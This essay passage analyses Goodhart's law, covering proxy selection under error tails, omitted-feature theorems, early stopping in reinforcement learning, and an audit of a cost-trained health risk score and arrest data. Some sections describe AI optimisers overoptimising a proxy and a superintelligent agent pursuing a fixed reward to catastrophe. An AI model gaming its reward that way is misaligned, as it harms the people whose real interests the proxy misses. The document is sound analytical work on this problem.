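Candidates selected on the proxy thus average half their proxy scores on the target, and 71% of what candidates selected on a perfect measure would average. This is still much better than a random draw, which averages 0, and stricter selection raises the average further, to 2.38 for the top 0.1%. An analyst who knows the two variances can correct the overestimate by halving every score, but this leaves the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't improve the choice. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable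 for any inexact measure.

Among the top 1%, the correlation between proxy and target is only about 0.30. Selecting more strictly on the proxy would still raise the target, so the low correlation doesn't mean the proxy has nearly stopped working.

### Why the tails of the error matter

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens when large errors are more common. They kept the assumption that error and target are independent, but varied the error's tail, which is how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

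Suppose a proxy equals the target plus an independent error. The target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random candidate averages 0.5, and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Candidates whose proxy exceeds 1 make up the top 10%, and they average 0.90 on the target. The top 0.1% also average 0.90. The averages match because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the expected amount by which an error exceeds a threshold is the same for every threshold. Beyond a proxy of 1, further selection therefore picks out larger errors without raising the average target.

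In the next example, the error follows a power law. It is always at least 0.1, and the probability that it exceeds a larger value *x* is 0.001/*x*³. Most errors are small, and their standard deviation (0.087) is below that of the exponential errors (0.1). Across all candidates, the proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with the target, which most users of scores would be very pleased with. For any threshold *m* of 1.1 or more, candidates with a proxy score above *m* average *m*/(2*m* − 1) on the target.

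| Proxy above | Share of candidates | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 1.1, a candidate with a target of 1 is 1,331 times as likely to pass as one with a target of 0. At a threshold of 5, the first candidate is only about twice as likely to pass, because it needs an error of at least 4 and the second needs an error of at least 5. The candidates that pass are then close to a random sample of those with very large errors. They still never do worse than a random draw, but they do worse than candidates chosen by milder selection.

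If the target instead has a heavier tail than the error, a very high proxy score almost certainly reflects a very high target value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates then approaches 1. An investor looking for the rare company that will grow a thousandfold may be in this position, provided her misjudgements are not that large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the power-law example, it implies that selecting fewer than about 30% of candidates may be counterproductive, but the average target keeps rising until selection narrows to roughly the top 7%.

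### When the error depends on the target

A proxy's error often depends on the target. Suppose honest posts on a social network get about as many clicks as they deserve, while malicious rumours mostly get few but occasionally reach millions of people. The network's most-clicked posts could then be mostly rumours. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. They prove that as selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average target value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

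El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change the user's tastes. The measure gave the user's original taste ten times its true weight, and so underestimated how far the recommender would shift it. Over 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best setting by true satisfaction had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, while the best setting by the measure had one of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a measure can correlate fairly well with the true goal overall even when its top-ranked setting is terrible by that goal.

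Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. With normal distributions, let *a* be the variance of the target, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better candidates tend to have larger errors. When the threshold is high, each extra point of proxy brings about

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

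extra points of target. If the target varies more than the error, this is always positive, so the target keeps rising.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. The gain per point is 0.8 if error and target are independent, 0.71 if their covariance *c* is 0.25, and 1 if *c* is −0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi infer that negative covariance is good for the target. That is true when the threshold score is fixed, but a school with forty places fixes the number of pupils instead. Negative covariance narrows the spread of the proxy, so the top 1% have lower proxy scores. Their average on the target is 2.31 with negative covariance, 2.38 with none and 2.52 with positive, the reverse of the order for gain per point.

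The same distinction matters for their heavy-tailed example. The target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the error follows a power law, and the largest errors go to the worst candidates. Above a high threshold *m*, the average target is about

(*h*/*m*)^*k*,

where *h* is the smallest possible error and *k* is larger for a lighter tail. With *h* = 1 and a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for *k* = 2 and 0.0001 for *k* = 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress the surprise that a lighter tail makes the target fall faster. But a lighter tail also makes a proxy above 10 much rarer. In this model the share of candidates above the threshold is also about (*h*/*m*)^*k*, so the top 1% average about 0.01 on the target whatever the tail. A random draw would average 1. It is the dependence that makes selection worse than drawing lots here.

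The two papers define "weak" and "strong" versions of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when the correlation among top candidates goes to zero and strong when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the target. They call the law benign if the correlation vanishes but the target still reaches its maximum, weak if the target stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

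| Target | Error | Average target as selection gets stricter | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform | Exponential, independent | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the general average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest for bad candidates | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

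The later terms are more useful to someone choosing candidates, who wants good ones and has no use for a correlation as such.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these theorems that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A training objective leaves out many human preferences, so its error can grow in many directions, and they think the error is unlikely to have the thinner tail. They may be right, but this is still a conjecture, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and, as they say themselves, nobody can observe the tail in question.

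### Features that the proxy leaves out

Another approach is to model a proxy as leaving out part of the target, rather than as the target plus an error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several features that people value, and an optimiser that maximises a proxy covering only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value.

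Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the original state did not maximise it.

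Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website whose goals are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If it maximises only revenue plus quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each.

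Driving a feature to its minimum is sometimes the right choice. Suppose true value is *x* + 2*y*, the two features may add up to at most 5, and the proxy counts only *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of that limit as a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy, which drives *x* to its minimum, also maximises true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome of their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal".

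A second theorem therefore adds a compactness condition. For any level of true value, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach at least that level, ignoring the features' lower limits, must be closed and bounded. This means that nobody can keep lowering one feature forever and make up for it with the others. Under this condition, the optimiser will push true value below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers questioned how far the results apply to real settings and complained that the conditions are not very transparent.

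One reason to doubt that the theorem applies in real settings is that it assumes lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. Suppose a hospital scores itself on survival and leaves out nurses' morale. If nurses with low morale make more mistakes, a manager who maximises survival has to keep morale up, and the theorem does not apply. It applies where improving the omitted feature lowers the proxy, as making headlines more honest may reduce clicks.

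### Neth's example and his two conditions

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm. His example has two features, *x* for happiness and *y* for beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources require

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Suppose true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the two features can't be negative and must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* = 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximising the proxy reduces *y* to 0, so 2^*x* = 19, and both *x* and true value are about 4.25.

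Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). One possible path for the optimiser is to use up the spare resources and then trade *y* for *x*:

| State (*x*, *y*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first and then falls well below where it began. The last step lowers beauty by one unit and raises happiness by 0.08, so a proxy that measures only happiness still increases.

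From (2, 2) the optimiser ends at the same place, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The theorem implies only that things would get worse if beauty could fall far enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit. For example, passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve keeps it between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change and the optimiser does the same damage, but compactness now fails.

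He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every state with the highest attainable true value. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy does not lead to the best state. Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state contains plenty of beauty.

Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

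Actual Balance assumes most of what it is meant to prove. The first theorem shows that the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than now. We must still find out whether a given situation is more like (3, 3) or (2, 2), and no theorem can settle that. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems fair for a university department that maximises its number of publications and may end up flooding journals with versions of one paper. It is less convincing for an institution that is failing at everything, which could gain a lot from pursuing almost any sensible number.

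Neth's main results concern proxies that count some of the features that matter. The school's proxy is different because absence is not a part of need. Neth notes that the first theorem still covers such cases, because its proof requires only that the optimiser's objective always increases with the proxy. If what people care about competes with the proxy for resources and the proxy does not count it, optimisation drives it to its minimum too, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

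### Changing the proxy or using several

If any fixed proxy eventually goes wrong, one could keep changing it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to do this in their model. At each stage, the designer works out how much true value each feature adds per unit of resources. The designer then includes only the features with the highest and lowest figures in the proxy and holds the rest constant.

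On the website whose four features start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, revenue is the easiest feature to improve, and well-being is one of the two hardest. Maximising the sum of revenue and well-being would move both to about 4.9 and raise the total from 18 to 19.8. The next proxy would use quality and diversity. If compactness holds, repeating this process leads to the best attainable state.

As Neth objects, this requires the site to measure every feature, including community well-being, and to know how much each contributes to true value. People use proxies because they can't do that. The method also requires the unmeasured features to stay constant while the optimiser works on the others, and someone would have to measure them to check.

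Using several proxies at once is less demanding. With normal errors, the top 1% by one proxy averaged 1.88 on the target. The top 1% by the average of four proxies with independent errors of the same size averages 2.38, not far from the ideal 2.67. If half of each error's variance comes from a source that all the proxies share, four proxies give 2.09, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 2.18. A shocking headline, for example, raises clicks, shares and time on the page together, so counting all three may correct very little.

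When errors have heavy tails, averaging proxies helps only somewhat, because one enormous error can still raise the average. Ranking candidates by the lower of two scores is much safer, because a bad candidate then ranks high only if both scores contain enormous errors. In the power-law example, selecting 1 candidate in 2,700 by one proxy gave an average target value of 0.67. With two such proxies and independent errors, selecting the same share by the lower score gives 0.94.

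These calculations assume that the errors are independent of the target and, in the last case, of each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave how best to combine proxies to future work. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still omit something that nobody knows how to measure, and the first theorem then applies to the whole set.

### Stopping early

In Neth's example, an optimiser that stopped as soon as true value began to fall would stop at (3.58, 3), with a true value of 6.58. From (2, 2), it could use the spare resources to reach (4, 2) and stop there, with a true value of 6. Neth calls stopping in this way "chill optimization". It requires only that someone can tell whether things are getting better or worse, but that can be hard because the damage may take years to appear or may have an unrelated cause.

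In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule that doesn't require observing the target. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Each way of behaving can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often the program takes each action in each situation. The points it can reach form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in this space, so training on a proxy means moving in the proxy's direction.

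If the true reward points less than 90 degrees away from the proxy, the walk at first increases both rewards. Then it hits a face of the solid and has to move along that face. This still increases the proxy reward, but it may now reduce the true reward.

Suppose the designer knows only that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most 30 degrees. If a face turns the walk 70 degrees away from the proxy, the walk could be as much as 100 degrees away from the true reward, in which case every step reduces the true reward. Each step along the face gains only cos 70° = 0.34 as much proxy reward as a step of the same length straight towards the proxy. In general, a step can reduce the true reward once this fraction falls below sin *θ*, where *θ* is the largest angle the designer thinks possible. For 30 degrees, sin *θ* is 0.5, so the program should stop when a step gains less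 than half as much proxy reward as it would straight towards the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They drew the rewards at random and blended them to make the proxies, so we can infer little from this percentage about carefully designed proxies. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of world. The loss arises because the rule stops optimisation when any true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

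The guarantee also depends on the designer's estimate of the angle. If the designer thinks the proxy is within 30 degrees of the true reward but it is 50 degrees off, the program may do as much harm as if it had not stopped early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from expensive judgements of the true reward, such as an expert's. So even this rule requires some measurement of the target, though perhaps only on a sample.

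Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle, by stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the size of the model. Their argument supports caution, but developers who do not know the breaking point cannot know how large a margin is sufficient.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They compare a robot that knows nothing with a superintelligent robot that pursues a reward chosen at random. The ignorant robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The superintelligent one would rearrange the world to suit its reward, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold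 between these two levels. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, though a designer would still have to find that amount.

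### How long the long run is

Neth's results describe where an optimiser ends up, but not how fast it gets there or how long true value rises first. He regards this as the model's most important limitation, and addressing it would require assumptions about the path the optimiser takes. His model also leaves out strategic behaviour and mostly sets uncertainty aside. In practice, random events or a lack of control may keep an optimiser from ever reaching the state the theorem describes, though Neth thinks it unwise to rely on that.

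The tail results have a similar limit, because the harm may appear only when selection is extremely strict. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, both target and error followed power laws and the error had the heavier tail, so strict enough selection had to do harm. But the average target kept rising until selection reached roughly one candidate in four million. With the same distributions, a school that picks 40 pupils out of 600, or one in 15, would not reach the decline, but a website that chooses ten posts from a billion, or one in a hundred million, would be well past the point where it starts.

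## An audit of health costs used as a measure of health need

The harm a proxy does depends on how its errors relate to the target, which people who use scores can seldom observe. One large American hospital, however, had records of both what its patients cost and how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used those records to compare Black and White patients who had the same score from a commercial algorithm. The two groups went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

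### The care programme and its score

The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme for patients with complex health needs. Such programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are scarce. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their doctors and asked whether the programme would help.

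The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Commercial algorithms are usually trade secrets, so outsiders have to guess what they predict from how they behave, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs, scores and label. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, although the algorithm's stated goal was to predict health needs.

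The paper did not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

Let *R* be the risk score and *Y* an outcome in the following year. The score treats the two groups alike, in the sense the study used, if

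E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

at every level of *R*. When *Y* is cost, this was nearly true. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

At the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, they averaged 4.8 conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Costs at a given score could still be similar for the two groups because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses.

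Black patients cost more than White patients overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they had more illness (1.9 active conditions against 1.2). They also made up 17.7% of the patients the hospital flagged automatically, but only 11.9% of the sample. An auditor who looked only at average costs and the share of patients flagged might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

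The study did not establish why this hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they were getting care later. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on distrust, on doctors' prejudices, and on transport, jobs and childcare, which can keep poorer patients from getting care even when they have insurance. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, more took up preventive care when the doctor was Black. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the claims still show how much care each patient used.

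### What the figure of 46.5% means

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile of risk score, the flagged group, rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaces White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it. For example, it would replace a White patient who has two chronic conditions with a Black patient who has five. It continues pair by pair until the White patient at the margin is as ill as the Black patient.

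This figure is the Black share of the flagged group, not the share of Black patients who would get help. The sample contains about 100,000 patient-years (each is one patient observed for one year), of which 11,929 belong to Black patients. The top 3% is about 3,000 patient-years. The simulation raises the number of flagged Black patient-years from about 530 to 1,400, or from roughly 4% to 12% of all Black patient-years.

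The 46.5% figure also overstates what a better label could achieve. The simulation swaps patients according to the conditions they turned out to have in the year after scoring, which is information no model has when it scores them. It also only replaces White patients with Black ones, so a very ill White patient below the threshold stays there. The figure may also be sensitive to the details of the simulation. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, one of the paper's authors, describes the same kind of simulation but gives a rise from 17.7% to 36.1%.

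### Three labels and the doctors' choices

A more realistic test is to retrain the model with a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the remaining third.

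| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share almost doubles from the first row to the last. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. The group chosen by the chronic-conditions model has about 40% more of the population's chronic conditions than the group chosen by the total-cost model, and about a quarter less of the population's spending. But all three models do far better than chance, which would give 3% in each of the first three columns, so someone who judged them by overall accuracy could have defended any of them.

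The hospital did not rely on the score alone, since doctors had a say in who joined. In the end it enrolled 1.3% of the sample. The study compared those patients with the ones that four simulated rules would have chosen:

| Who enrols | Black share | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
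| Patients with the same scores and the most predicted conditions | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.83), and the enrolled patients had no more recorded illness than random patients with the same scores. But the doctors were asked who would benefit, and they may have known things about their patients that weren't in the records. Eligibility rules also affected who could join.

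The method in the third row keeps the cost score and uses predicted illness only to choose among patients with similar scores, yet it achieves most of the change shown in the last row. This is encouraging for a hospital that can't change its vendor's model.

### From benefit to need to cost

The hospital wanted to give its places to the patients whom the programme would help most, but nobody can observe that benefit. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use cost to stand for need. The study tested only the second assumption, that cost is a good measure of need. Suppose the programme would lower one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 10%. Even if need were measured perfectly, ranking by need would put the first patient ahead, although the second would gain four times as much.

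The hospital had already used the score to allocate places in the programme, so the programme itself might have changed the health measures in the study. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. Ruling this out supports their comparison of illness at equal scores, but it also means the study can't show how much worse off a patient was for missing a place.

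The data didn't measure need directly either. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and a patient gets a diagnosis only by seeing a doctor. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out when one proxy can expose bias in another. If race makes no difference to how many conditions doctors record among people with the same need, then a racial difference in recorded conditions at the same score implies a racial difference in need. But without further assumptions, an audit that finds no difference in recorded conditions doesn't show that need is equal, because a noisy record can hide a real difference.

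Doctors probably don't record the same share of Black and White patients' conditions, but they would have to record Black patients' conditions much more completely to overturn the result. If they recorded 80% of Black patients' conditions, they would have to record only 63% of White patients' for the true numbers to be equal at the threshold. It seems more likely that they record Black patients' conditions less completely, since Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). If doctors recorded 70% of Black patients' conditions and 80% of White patients', the true difference would be about 2.1 conditions rather than 1.

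Biomarkers, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, provide another check, with different weaknesses from a count of conditions. They don't depend on whether a doctor entered a diagnosis for billing, and they show how severe an illness is, whereas mild and dangerous diabetes add equally to a count. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg), higher long-term blood sugar (by 0.6 percentage points of HbA1c), worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues extrapolate from other studies that the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

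Biomarkers are still available only for patients who come in for care. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for organisations that use such tools, concedes this for blood pressure and recommends checking a score against as many measures of need as possible. Laboratory tests have a further problem. A doctor may order a blood sugar test only when she suspects diabetes, and if she waits for stronger signs in Black patients, the Black patients she tests will look sicker than Black patients in general. This is less of a problem for blood pressure, which clinics measure routinely. The difference appeared in blood pressure too, and it would be odd if separate flaws in diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests all exaggerated Black patients' illness.

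### The case for predicting cost

Developers have good reasons to predict cost. Insurers already record it for everyone, and it combines many illnesses into one number. In *Scientific American*'s "Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm," Obermeyer himself says that cost summarizes need efficiently and that the data don't need cleaning. Predicting cost was also the norm. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

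The stronger argument for predicting cost is that the programme was partly meant to save money. The hospital bore some of the financial risk of caring for the patients in the study under their contracts, so it had reason to look for expensive patients. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce it, while others use it to stand for need. For the first group, cost is at least close to the target. UnitedHealth made a similar argument in its reply to the study. According to the Star Tribune, the company said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

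Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, but argue that total cost was the wrong measure of it. As they read the evidence, care management prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but raises spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. In the experiment, the group selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs and was 21.0% Black. The group selected by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs and was 14.1% Black.

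This answer seems right but incomplete, and it doesn't require the hospital to care about fairness. The "avoidable" cost label includes all emergency and hospital costs, even the cost of treating injuries from a car crash, which no nurse could have prevented. The best label for saving money would be the amount the programme saves on each patient, which is again a benefit that nobody observes.

UnitedHealth's reply is true but doesn't address the criticism. The study had already found that the score predicted cost well, and the dispute was over whether hospitals should use it to find patients who need help. A company may sell a cost predictor to buyers who want to know about costs. But if the company or its customers call the output a measure of health needs, predicting cost accurately doesn't justify that description.

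### Replications and reanalyses

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

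This replication is valuable because it extends the result beyond one hospital, and because the company had no obvious reason to want that result. The 84% figure is weaker evidence, because the new label included health and the test measured health, so part of the improvement was almost guaranteed. The figure also comes from an experiment, and the researchers, who were not paid for the work, said only that they hoped to put improvements into a future version.

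*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), by other researchers, reports a similar pattern in a nationally representative American survey, along with simple adjustments that reduced the disparity in models trained on the survey data. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues say they have repeated the finding with other partners, most of whom they don't name. They also describe a related problem in emergency departments, where nurses commonly sort arriving patients with an index that depends partly on how many resources each patient will probably use. At one academic medical centre, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

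The original patient records are confidential, but the 2019 researchers released a synthetic version that imitates their statistical patterns. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) uses it to estimate how often high cost wrongly suggests that a patient is very ill, and how often low cost wrongly suggests the opposite. Both error rates differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. A hospital that corrected its cost score using only patients outside the programme could therefore score those inside it incorrectly.

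Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the same synthetic data to test a different remedy, which was to keep cost as the label but remove some inputs. Their full model used 150 inputs. Their simpler one dropped past spending and demographics, leaving 128 measures of current health. The simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, however many places were available, and also selected more Black patients.

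Past spending can distort a model's scores in the same way as the calendar of hospital appointments in the school example. If two patients have identical diagnoses but one spent ten times as much last year, the model will give that patient a higher score, even if the difference only reflects who can get appointments. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study models that are linear in an extra input, such as past spending. They prove that dropping this input improves predictions of the target if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs, or it is uncorrelated with the target.

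Checking that condition requires some data on the target or a well-founded assumption about it. The health example also has a limitation that favours the simpler model. Its inputs are records of current illness, and it is tested against next year's records of illness. If doctors have failed to diagnose a patient's illness, it could be missing from both, and the test would not count the model's failure to find that patient as a mistake.

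### Cost-trained scores after 2019

On 25 October 2019, within about a day of the study's publication, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth. They asked the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. US Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to executives at major insurers.

More than four years later, in February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in written testimony that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many cost predictors still claimed to predict "health risks" or "health needs" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*). He proposed that public health programmes reject such claims from developers and test each algorithm's predictions on independent data. He did not say how many products or hospitals were involved, and he has an interest in the subject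 as co-founder of a company that offers a free service for evaluating medical algorithms. His testimony is good evidence that cost-trained scores remained in use despite the publicity, but it can't show how common they were in 2025 or 2026.

A hospital can check its own score for this problem without access to the inner workings of the vendor's model. The method in the *Playbook* is to sort patients into bands by score and plot the average level of illness in each band, separately for each group of patients. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, its members have to be more ill to get the same help. The hospital should then repeat the plot with blood pressure, laboratory results and any other measures of illness it has.

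## Audits of arrest, sepsis and engagement scores

Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the health-cost score because the hospital had recorded both how ill its patients were and what they cost. Auditors in other fields have had to find a second measure elsewhere. For crime, they have used victims' reports and a health survey; for sepsis, the times at which doctors ordered tests and drugs; and for social media, users' answers when asked what they want to see. None of these is the target, and an audit can prove more when its second measure is closer to the target.

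### Rearrest and reoffending

American courts use risk scores such as COMPAS when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but developers usually train such models on whether police arrested the person again within some period. These labels omit people who reoffend if nobody reports the crime or the police never identify the offender, and they include innocent people whom the police arrest by mistake.

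Most violent crimes don't lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey of victims which estimated that people reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019. In the paper's data from 16 states, police made an arrest in about half of the assaults they knew of and a quarter of the rapes and robberies.

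This matters more because police don't miss minor crimes at random. They find drug and traffic offences mostly where they go looking, and members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. Researchers who check risk scores have therefore tended to use arrests for violent crime, which some consider almost free of racial bias. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime, and the racial mix of the people they arrest roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. Some earlier studies even found that police arrested Black violent offenders less often than White ones.

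Fogliato and colleagues tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records include the offender's race even when police made no arrest, so one can calculate the arrest rate for each race.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
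|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The gap is large for robbery and both kinds of assault, and small for murder and rape. In every row police arrested White offenders more often, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by biased arrest data.

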